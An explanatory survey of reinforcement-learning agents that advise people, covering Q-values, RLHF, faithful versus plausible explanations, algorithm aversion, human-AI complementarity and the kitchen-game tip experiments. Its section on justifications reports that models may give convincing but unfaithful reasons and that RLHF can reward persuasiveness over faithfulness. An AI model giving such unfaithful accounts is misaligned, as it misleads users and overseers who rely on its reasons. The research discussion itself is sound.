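# Reinforcement learning agents as advisers: how they recommend, how they justify, and how people rely on them

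## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to advise a person?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI system, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have mostly used RL to build agents that act on their own, such as game players and robot controllers. RL can also produce an adviser, which recommends an action to a person and lets them decide. For example, an agent that has learned from the records of millions of earlier taxi trips can recommend which part of the city a driver with an empty cab should head for next.

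In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such an adviser for a simulated taxi, using data from 186 million trips that New York's yellow cabs made between January 2015 and June 2016. The simulation divides the city into a 20-by-20 grid and time into ten-minute steps. The *state* is the information the agent receives at each step, which consists of the taxi's location, the number of available taxis in each cell, and the number of passengers that a network inside the adviser predicts for each cell. An *action* is moving up to two cells or staying put. The *reward* is 10 points for dropping off a passenger and minus 1 for every step without one, over a nine-hour shift of 54 steps. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over the shift.

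An empty taxi loses a point whichever way it turns, so the agent can't rank the moves by immediate reward. It ranks them by their *Q-values* instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, defines a Q-value as the total reward expected from taking a given action now and then following a given policy. An adviser needs Q-values that assume the best available choices at later steps. Suppose the driver has an hour of the shift left, or six steps, and can choose from three moves. The numbers are invented, and demand in this small city is certain, so no averaging is needed.

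| Move now | Reward in each of the six steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the railway station | −1, −1, −1, +10, −1, +10 | 16 |
| Wait outside the hotel | −1, +10, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 5 |
| Turn west to the market | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −6 |

The station is half an hour away, but a train will bring two fares. A guest will come out of the hotel after ten minutes and ask to go to a suburb where nobody needs a taxi. The market has closed, and a driver who goes there first will reach the other two places too late. After twenty minutes, the driver who waited at the hotel has 9 points and the driver who set off for the station has minus 2. Their scores are equal after forty minutes, and the driver who chose the station takes the lead only with the last fare.

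The agent does not have to play out the whole hour to find these values. Bellman's equation, on which many RL methods rest, gives the Q-value of a move as the reward for this step plus the best Q-value available in the state that comes next:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the move, r the reward for the step, s′ the next state and a′ any move available to the taxi there; E is the average over chance outcomes. For the station the sum is −1 + 17 = 16. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. The table uses γ = 1. At 0.9 per step the station still scores higher than the hotel, by about 9.8 to 5.2. At 0.7 the hotel scores higher, by 4.8 to 2.7, so the advice changes even though conditions in the city are the same. A driver who hears only "go to the station" cannot tell how much weight the adviser's designers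 gave to future rewards.

### Between the recommendation and the street

The same agent could control a driverless taxi without any change to its training. The policy would select the station and the car would go there, which is automation. With a driver at the wheel, the agent proposes an action and the driver carries out that action or another. The next state and the reward depend on what the driver does. According to Schleibaum and colleagues, the driver may choose a different action because they don't trust the agent or don't understand why it proposes the move. The station's Q-value of 16 also depends on the driver being willing to keep going for half an hour without a fare.

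Some systems fall between advice and automation because they limit a person's options but leave the final choice to them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) uses an agent's valuations, such as its Q-values, to select a smaller set of actions for the person to choose from. The researchers tune the narrowing based on the results people achieve.

Once a person may decline, it is no longer obvious what the agent ought to learn, and builders of advisers have gone three ways.

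The simplest approach is to leave the person out of the training. The agent learns the task, and the action it would take becomes the advice. The taxi adviser works this way. Its reward consists of fares and empty steps, and it recommends the move with the highest Q-value. The reward does not depend on whether a driver finds the recommendation clear or is likely to follow it.

Other researchers make helping the thing to be learned. The result is an *assistance policy*, whose actions are ways of helping a person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to choose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictitious person, described by age, health, goals and preferences. On each question their policy can give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show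 both, or offer both on request. Its state describes the participant as well as the question. It includes how well the participant has done so far on the concept at issue and a questionnaire score for "need for cognition", a person's inclination towards demanding thought. The reward is

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p records whether the participant answered the current question correctly, d whether the participant later answered a test question correctly without any AI help, and λ, between 0 and 1, how much the later test counts. With λ at 0, the policy learns to produce right answers now. With λ at 1, it earns reward only for what the person has learned. In both cases the reward comes from the person's own answer, so a correct recommendation that the person rejects earns nothing for being correct.

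An expert, rather than RL, worked out which exercises suited whom, and the researchers deliberately made a fixed share of the AI's suggestions wrong. The RL policy learned when to show a suggestion and in what form. Its state included whether the AI's suggestion on the current question was correct. No deployed adviser would have this information, and the researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. *More Than Irrational* (2025) divides the work similarly. Its RL policy uses an estimate of the user's cognitive limits to choose between doing nothing, hinting at an action and jogging the user's memory. Fixed rules then fill in the hint. The reward weighs the usefulness of the help against a penalty for intervening.

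Suppose we rebuild the taxi adviser along these lines. Its actions are now "recommend the station", "recommend the station and say why" and "stay silent", and its reward is what the driver actually earns. If the driver never leaves the hotel, recommending the station gives the adviser the hotel's 5 points.

Language models are the advisers that most people have used. A driver can ask one where to find passengers on a wet Thursday evening and get an answer in sentences. Developers shape these answers partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a new answer. Finally, the language model produces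 answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

This basic recipe rewards the model for answers that people would be expected to prefer. The reward doesn't depend on what the driver decides or how much he earns that evening. Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best and describes much of its effect as a matter of style. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer and a warm one give much the same advice, to practise a little and get some rest, but people may well prefer one of them, and training on their preferences teaches the model to favour that style. Besides RLHF, developers now use RL with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the result, as is possible for many mathematical problems. Advice on whether to change jobs can't be checked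 this way, so training for it has to rely more on people's preferences.

### When people advise the agent

In much of the RL literature, "advice" is what a person gives to an agent that is still learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work. People rate what the agent does, tell it which action to take, state preferences or demonstrate the task. The usual aim is an agent that performs the task better, often eventually without human help.

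Advising a learning agent is a different problem from advising a person. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, study learners such as a simulated four-legged robot that receives advice on its movements while it trains. The learner stores each piece of advice and may use it again in a similar situation. The adviser is also a trained network, set to give advice half of the time and to be right either always or nine times in ten. The study measures success by the reward the learner collects. Trust, understanding and the right to refuse do not arise, because the learner applies the advised action when advice comes. RLHF involves both directions, since people's preferences first guide the model and the model then advises people.

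### Convincing reasons and faithful ones

A driver who is free to refuse the advice to go to the station can ask the adviser why. The reason the adviser gives is its *justification*, whether or not that reason led to the advice. A justification is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the advice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and point out that an explanation can have one without the other.

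Suppose the station has the highest Q-value because the prediction network forecasts a crowd there. The explanation "Many passengers will be waiting at the station" is faithful, and most drivers would find it convincing. "The roads to the station are clear" might convince them just as well, but it is unfaithful because the agent receives no traffic data. A printout of every number in the network would be faithful but would not convince drivers. "Because it is Thursday" would be neither faithful nor convincing if the day made no difference to the result.

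Advice can be bad even when the explanation for it is faithful or convincing. If the train is late, a faithful reason will have supported a wasted trip. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the model's output, regardless of whether the output is correct or the explanation is faithful.

Checking whether people decide better with a justification measures how useful it is, not whether it faithfully reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly rests. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system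 reached its answers. In other settings, unfaithfulness causes harm. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of the grounds, and takes that account for the model's real reasoning.

People cannot tell whether a justification is faithful to the model's computation by inspecting it either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would hardly need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. One test removes the factor presented as decisive from the input and checks whether the output changes. For the taxi, that would mean deleting the predicted crowd at the station and checking whether the station still has the highest Q-value. If it does, the crowd was probably not the reason. Different tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with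 Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that their results can vary across tasks and models, so how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

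It is especially hard to tell whether a convincing reason is also faithful when it comes from a language model, because the model writes its advice and its reasons in the same fluent prose. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), this text often reads like a logical derivation, and may even be a valid one, while leaving out factors that were critical to the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that such coherent reasoning can lead users into overreliance, meaning that they follow wrong advice. Basic RLHF offers little protection because the people who compare two answers see only the text, not the computation behind it. Their preferences can therefore reward persuasive reasons without directly rewarding faithfulness.

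## How well do people judge when to follow machine advice?

A driver who hears "go to the station" has to judge whether the adviser is right this time. Researchers usually study this judgement by having participants answer a question alone, then answer it again after seeing the advice. The difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced the participant.

When the answer is a number, researchers express the movement as *weight on advice*:

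weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is the fraction of the distance they move from their own estimate toward the adviser's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it. For example, if someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives an estimate of 163 and settles on 153, the weight is 0.5. The right weight depends on how good the advice is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that someone who receives an estimate from one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, a weight of 0.5. In earlier experiments people moved only 30 to 35% of the way.

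A driver choosing between the station and the hotel can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers count how often people switch answers. In an invented example, a driver makes 100 such choices, first alone and then with advice, and keeps the first answer whenever the adviser agrees with it.

| Driver's first answer | Advice | Cases | Driver switches | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
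| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 18 | 76 |

In these 100 cases, the driver alone would have been right 70 times and the adviser 80 times. With the advice, the driver is right 76 times. Perfect reliance would give 90, because in ten cases neither has the right answer. The driver falls 14 short of that by rejecting right advice in eight cases (*underreliance*) and giving up a correct answer for wrong advice in six (*overreliance*). The advice helps the driver, but 76 is still below the adviser's 80, so there is no *complementarity*, which would require the two together to do better than either alone.

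More trust would not produce complementarity here. A driver who always followed the adviser would recover the eight points lost to underreliance but lose four more to overreliance, for a score of 80. Scoring above 80 requires telling good advice from bad, which this driver cannot do. The driver switches in 60% of disagreements whether the adviser is right (12 of 20) or wrong (6 of 10). Someone who switched at random in 60% of disagreements would also score 76 on average.

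In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) measure how well people judge when to follow advice using two percentages. The first is how often people switch when the advice is right and their first answer was wrong (60% here). The second is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong (40% here). The two add up to 100% if people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, so a higher sum means they have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

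### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts, and that experts are reluctant to believe it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of when people reject the better forecaster. In the first, 361 participants and a statistical model used the same application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates.

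The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw each student's true result. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and the fourth skipped the practice. All the participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. A forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

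The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened in two further studies in which participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, even though people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

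Of the participants who saw both human and model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. These participants were still less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. In exploratory questions, participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may be why they forgave human errors more readily.

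Many people still chose the model after seeing it err. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In this group, 55% of those who had seen the model perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight of 164. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and the others read that it came from people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those people's guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was credited to an algorithm (a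 "weight on advice" of 0.45), and 30% when it was credited to people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and 149 on the people's.

Participants also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for research on judgement and decision-making, to predict the attraction result. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

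The two sets of results are compatible, because participants in the second set never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how seeing errors affects people's choices. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were indifferent.

The studies also differed in whose judgement people could choose instead of the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues used the airline task but didn't show anyone how accurate the forecasts were. They found that 88% of people based their bonus on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when it was their own. People's confidence in their own judgement therefore explains some of the resistance to algorithms. It doesn't explain all of it, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model make errors made people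 less willing to use it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

People may have no fixed attitude to algorithms in general. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in diverse settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, and many others kept their original view.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm had based its advice on the estimates of 314 people, and told others that the advice came from one person chosen at random. The researchers reasoned that participants should have given the algorithm's advice a weight of 1, which means adopting it outright, and the single person's a weight of 0.5. The average weights were 0.34 and 0.24. Experience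 in forecasting did not help. In another experiment, 70 people who worked in American national security gave less weight to advice from any source than 301 online participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when both groups had algorithmic advice.

All these tasks asked for separate judgements, each with its own correct answer. Neither set of experiments tested decisions like the driver's, where the benefit of an RL agent's advice may come late. The trip to the station can look like a mistake for most of an hour. If people lose confidence in algorithms as quickly as the forecasting studies suggest, the driver may give up on the adviser before the second train passenger appears. A driver who stays at the hotel never finds out how the trip to the station would have turned out.

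### Do people and AI do better together?

Aversion and appreciation describe how much people tend to follow an adviser overall. People's performance indicates whether they follow it in the right cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people performed alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

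The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The typical result therefore resembles the invented driver's 76, above the person's score and below the adviser's. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because statistical tests suggested that studies finding such gains were more likely to be published. The tests showed no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

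Results depended on the kind of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as the taxi driver does, the combination of human and machine did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain is uncertain, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

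It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
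|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Switching at random would always produce a score between those of the person and the AI. To reach 90% on birds, participants must therefore have recognised, at least some of the time, when the AI was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice on it. Their data cannot confirm this hypothesis, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the person's and the AI's errors may have overlapped more in some tasks than in others, and if both fail on the same cases, even perfect judgement about when to switch will gain little.

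The hypothesis implies that when an adviser has mastered its task, the people who gain most from it, those who do much worse without it, may also be the least able to spot its mistakes. Giving people explanations or statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

These averages are a poor guide to any single system, because nearly 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance in sampling. The comparison with the AI alone matters less where the law or safety requires a person to decide. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch rare but very serious errors, which an average score can hide.

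The meta-analysis covers few systems like the language models people now consult. Its search ended in June 2023, and only about a tenth of its effect sizes came from creation tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues note that experiments with generative AI tended to leave out how well the AI did alone. Without that score, researchers can tell whether a chatbot helped people, but not whether people using the chatbot did better than it would have alone.

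### Showing people the adviser's mistakes

A study by He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether practice helps people tell good advice from bad. Its 234 participants had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Each participant judged ten reviews, answering before and after seeing the advice. The adviser highlighted the ten words that most influenced its prediction, and it was right on 80% of the reviews.

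Next, 177 of the participants trained on eight more reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading, said whether the advice was right, and received feedback on both. The adviser was wrong on half of these reviews because the researchers wanted to show its weaknesses as well as its strengths. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged ten final reviews, and the adviser was again right on eight of them.

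The researchers expected trained participants to rely on the adviser more appropriately. Instead, they did slightly worse:

| Participants who received the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched when the advice was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Before the training, the last two shares added up to 102%, which means participants switched towards wrong advice about as often as towards right advice. After the training, the sum was 91%, because participants had become less willing to take good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. Both sums are rough, since each set of ten reviews contained only two pieces of wrong advice.

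The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the changes in reliance were not. The changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the trained groups and the group that received no feedback, so some of the decline could have come from tiredness or from differences between the two sets of reviews. The study gives good reason to doubt that this training helped, and weaker evidence that it reduced reliance.

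He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the adviser's weaknesses put people off relying on it, which would fit findings on algorithm aversion. But participants had underrated the adviser from the start. On average they thought it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight, and their estimate for the last ten was almost the same. They also believed their own final answers were right more often than the adviser's, although their accuracy averaged 64% over the two sets and the adviser's 80%. Training that draws attention to an adviser's mistakes is poorly suited to people who already trust it too little.

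Making recommendations less reliable may also help people who trust an adviser too much, although it makes the advice worse. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) ran two studies of recommender systems, with 526 and 529 participants. Explanations and control over the system could lead people to trust it too much, and less reliable recommendations reduced the problem by leaving people to use their own judgement.

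In the Delft study, the participants who did worst on the first ten reviews also had the lowest opinion of the adviser. The bottom quarter thought it had been right about 4.7 times in ten, and the top quarter about 6.9. He and colleagues link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overestimate how well they do it. But a low opinion of the adviser could also have caused the low scores. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so people who thought well of it and followed it would have scored higher for that reason alone.

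## How is a learned policy turned into advice a person can use?

The taxi adviser's policy is a network that takes in hundreds of numbers and produces a value for every move. A driver can't use this directly, so the builders have to decide how much to pass on and in what form. They can have the adviser name the single best action, state a short general rule, or offer a few good options for the driver to choose from.

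| Form of advice | What the driver might hear | When the adviser has to be running | What the driver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Go to the station" | At every decision | Whether to accept |
| General rule | "Late in the shift, don't wait outside the hotel" | Only beforehand | When the rule applies, and everything it leaves out |
| Reduced set | "The station or the hotel" | At every decision | Which of the two to choose |

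The simplest advice is to name the action with the highest Q-value. But "go to the station" doesn't tell the person whether the station beats the hotel by 11 points or by a tenth of a point. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) describes two situations in which this matters. If the adviser has learned from limited data, its top two actions may be statistically indistinguishable, so it has no good grounds for naming only one. Even with perfect knowledge of the task, several actions may be almost equally good, and the person may know something that should decide between them, as when a doctor knows which side effects a patient would rather avoid. Milani Fard and Pineau doubted that doctors would accept systems that prescribed one treatment and left no room for their judgement.

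An adviser can also alert people that a decision is critical without recommending what to do. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, calls these alerts attention signals and distinguishes them from action signals, which make explicit recommendations.

If a driver gets advice one action at a time, each action leads to a new state that needs another recommendation, up to 54 times in a shift. The driver could instead learn a rule before the shift starts, if somebody can find one worth learning.

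### Finding a rule in recorded decisions

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that looks for such rules, which they call tips. A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Where the condition doesn't hold, people carry on as they would have anyway. The ideal tip is the one that would raise people's total reward most if they followed it:

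ρ* = arg max J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

Here ρ is a tip, π_H is the policy people follow without help, and π_H ⊕ ρ is the behaviour of someone who follows the tip where it applies and otherwise acts as before. J is the expected total reward from this behaviour, and "arg max" picks the tip with the highest J.

The trouble is that nobody has records of people following a tip that doesn't exist yet, and running an experiment on every candidate would cost too much. The algorithm therefore works from records of people doing the task unaided:

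1. Train an RL agent on the task and estimate the Q-value of each action in each state.
2. Replay the recorded decisions. Wherever the tip's condition holds, replace the person's action with the one in the tip.
3. Add up the Q-values of the resulting actions, and average the total over all the recorded games.
4. Repeat this for every candidate and keep the tip with the highest score.

As a formula, the score of a tip is

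score(ρ) = (1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q*(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ)

where k is the number of recorded games, sᵢₜ is the state at step t of game i, aᵢₜ is what the person did there, and Q* is the Q-value assuming the best possible play afterwards.

Adding up Q-values makes sense, even though each one already covers the whole future, because the differences between them measure how much each decision loses. The driver who waits at the hotel (5 points) when the station is available (16 points) loses 11. If he makes no further mistakes, he ends with 16 − 11 = 5. In general, a person's expected total falls short of the best possible total by the sum of these losses over all the states the person passes through. Replacing an action with one that loses less reduces that sum, and the algorithm looks for the replacement that reduces it most.

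The states in that sum should be the ones people reach when they follow the tip, but the records contain only states people reached without it. The algorithm therefore assumes that a tip barely changes which states people reach. That would be a risky assumption for the taxi, because a driver who heads for the station spends the next half hour in places where drivers who stayed at the hotel never went. Bastani and colleagues report that the states didn't shift much in their experiments.

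The score is optimistic in two other ways. It assumes that everyone follows the tip. The actual probability that a person does so, called adherence, is hard to predict before anyone has seen the tip. The score also relies on Q*, which assumes that people play perfectly afterwards.

### Frequent mistakes and costly ones

A simpler method would be to compare people's decisions with the agent's, find the most common difference and tell people about it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver's records for one shift show two kinds of mistake.

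| Mistake | Times made | Q-value lost each time | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting on the wrong side of the street | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Driving to the market after it has closed | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Adding up the losses favors the market, where one correction is worth five times as much as the other ten combined. Someone who counted differences instead would tell the driver to cross the street.

Bastani and colleagues built the counting method to compare with their own. It replaces each Q-value in the score with the number of times the optimal policy takes that action in that state. It therefore gives higher scores for matching the optimal policy, whether or not doing so brings any benefit.

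Their own algorithm takes some account of frequency, discarding any tip whose condition holds in fewer than 10% of the recorded states, because estimates based on so few cases are unreliable. It would discard a rule about the market that applied at only one of the 54 steps in a shift, however useful the rule was. The algorithm also drops tips that contradict the agent's policy more than half the time. Such a tip might help on average, but people who repeatedly got wrong advice from it could become confused or stop trusting it.

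### The kitchen game

To test the tips, Bastani and colleagues had people manage a virtual kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, aiming to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12. The server plates one in a single step, while the chef takes 6. Players learn these times only by assigning the jobs. They often have to choose between giving a worker a job they're slow at and leaving them idle until a better one comes up.

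In the *normal* version, people played three rounds with a full staff. In the *disrupted* version, they played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. The best possible times are 20 steps with the chef and 34 without. The researchers first recorded 183 people playing the normal version and 172 playing the disrupted one, all without tips. The algorithm learned from the worst-performing quarter of these players, but it produced the same tips when given everyone's games.

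The main experiment had 1,317 new participants in the normal version and 1,011 in the disrupted one. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received no tip, another received the algorithm's tip, and a third received the counting method's tip. The fourth received a human tip, the one earlier players had most often chosen from a list of 13 or 14 as likely to help future players.

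| Source of the tip | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Counting method | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |

In the disrupted version, all four groups saw "chef should never plate" during the first two rounds, so they differed only in the advice they got after the chef left.

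Players with the algorithm's tip finished the last round of the normal version in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than each of the other groups, and 35% matched the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The difference was larger without the chef. Players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps, again significantly faster than the rest, and 19% found a perfect solution, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other groups. Players without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level that players with the algorithm's tip reached in their first round.

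The human tips also helped, but less. "Strategically leave some workers idle" is sound advice but doesn't specify which workers or when. "Server should cook once" is wrong because, according to Bastani and colleagues, the server has to cook twice to finish in 34 steps. The earlier players had seen that the server must start cooking once the chef has gone, but they underestimated how much cooking the server had to do.

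In the disrupted kitchen, people who received the counting method's tip, "sous-chef should plate twice", did worse than people who received no tip. The tip was correct, because the optimal policy has the sous-chef plate twice, and players who got the algorithm's tip ended up doing this without being told to. But players who started from the counting method's tip didn't discover that the server should cook twice. Bastani and colleagues point out that plating comes late in the game and that the hold-up is in the cooking. Their explanation is that the tip took players into unfamiliar situations without helping them act well there.

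This explanation is hard to reconcile with the assumption that tips barely change which states people reach. The assumption may have been good enough for ranking most tips but failed for this one. The algorithm could not have detected such a failure, because it scores a tip only in states that people reached without it.

The experiment also compared few tips, regardless of the number of participants, because each method contributed only one per kitchen. For the disrupted kitchen, the algorithm's first choice, "server should cook twice", was also the counting method's third choice. The results are strong evidence that this tip beats "sous-chef should plate twice", but much weaker evidence about how often one method will pick better tips than the other.

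### A popular tip and a useful one

Players followed the human tips more readily than the algorithm's, especially in the disrupted kitchen. The reason was the content of the tips rather than aversion to algorithms, since players didn't know where their tip had come from. They had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server away from the cooking, and the algorithm's tip was to have the server cook twice.

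*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), an earlier version of the study, quotes players' opinions of the advice. Several had ignored the tip "server should cook twice" until they got into difficulty, then tried it and did better. One tried it in the second round, did worse, tried it again without success and gave up. The share of players following the tip more than doubled over the four rounds.

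By contrast, players who received no tip were about as likely to let the server cook once as players who received the human tip recommending it. High compliance with that tip is therefore weak evidence that it influenced players. They seemed to follow it because it described what they were going to do anyway. Judging an adviser by how often people follow its recommendations would favor advice that matches what they already do.

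To test whether compliance was the obstacle, Bastani and colleagues tried to increase it among another 1,496 participants in the disrupted kitchen, all of whom received the algorithm's tip. During the first two rounds without the chef, the researchers paid some players to follow the tip, told others that high-performing players had followed it, and did both for a third group. A fourth group got advice that led up to the tip gradually.

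| Method | Change in compliance in the last round | Effect on completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | +18% | 0.4 steps faster |
| Payment and example of others | +13% | No significant change |
| Example of others | +8% | No significant change |

The gradual approach didn't meaningfully raise compliance by the end. Where compliance rose, it lasted after the payments stopped, but the players hardly finished any sooner. A player can have the server cook twice and still waste the time this frees up for the sous-chef. The players who did well with the tip had worked out the rest of the strategy around it. The tip remained available in every round it was meant for, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have played after it was removed.

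### Leaving several actions open

A rule covers a small part of a task and leaves the rest to the person, whereas an adviser that offers a reduced set of actions takes part in every decision.

Milani Fard and Pineau worked out a version of this idea in which the adviser offers a set of near-optimal actions in each state. They wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever the person chose, so they calculated the value of the sets on the assumption that the person always picks the worst action on offer:

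Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[min Q(s′, a′)]

This is Bellman's equation, except that it uses the worst action the adviser would offer in the next state instead of the best action available there. The change matters because small losses add up. If an adviser offers every move within 1 point of the best, a driver who makes six decisions could lose 6 points while choosing only from its list. Milani Fard and Pineau report an experiment in which people who navigated the web with hints based on such sets of actions outperformed both unaided people and the computer alone.

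Planning for the worst choice is cautious, since people rarely pick the worst option every time. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* instead tunes the action sets to people's actual results. The system rescales the agent's Q-values from 0 to 1, then keeps every action whose value is within a margin ε of the best.

If we rescale the taxi's three moves so that the best scores 1 and the worst 0, their values of 16, 5 and −6 become 1, 0.5 and 0. A margin of 0.1 allows only the station. A margin of 0.6 adds the hotel, and a margin of 1 adds the market, so the advice no longer rules anything out. Rescaling can hide how much the moves differ in value. Moves worth 16, 15.9 and 15.8 would also become 1, 0.5 and 0, and a margin of 0.1 would rule out two moves that were nearly as good as the best.

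The right margin, ε, depends on the people as well as the agent, and the only way to find it is to try different values. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. Here each value of ε is a machine, and each play is a whole game by a person using that margin.

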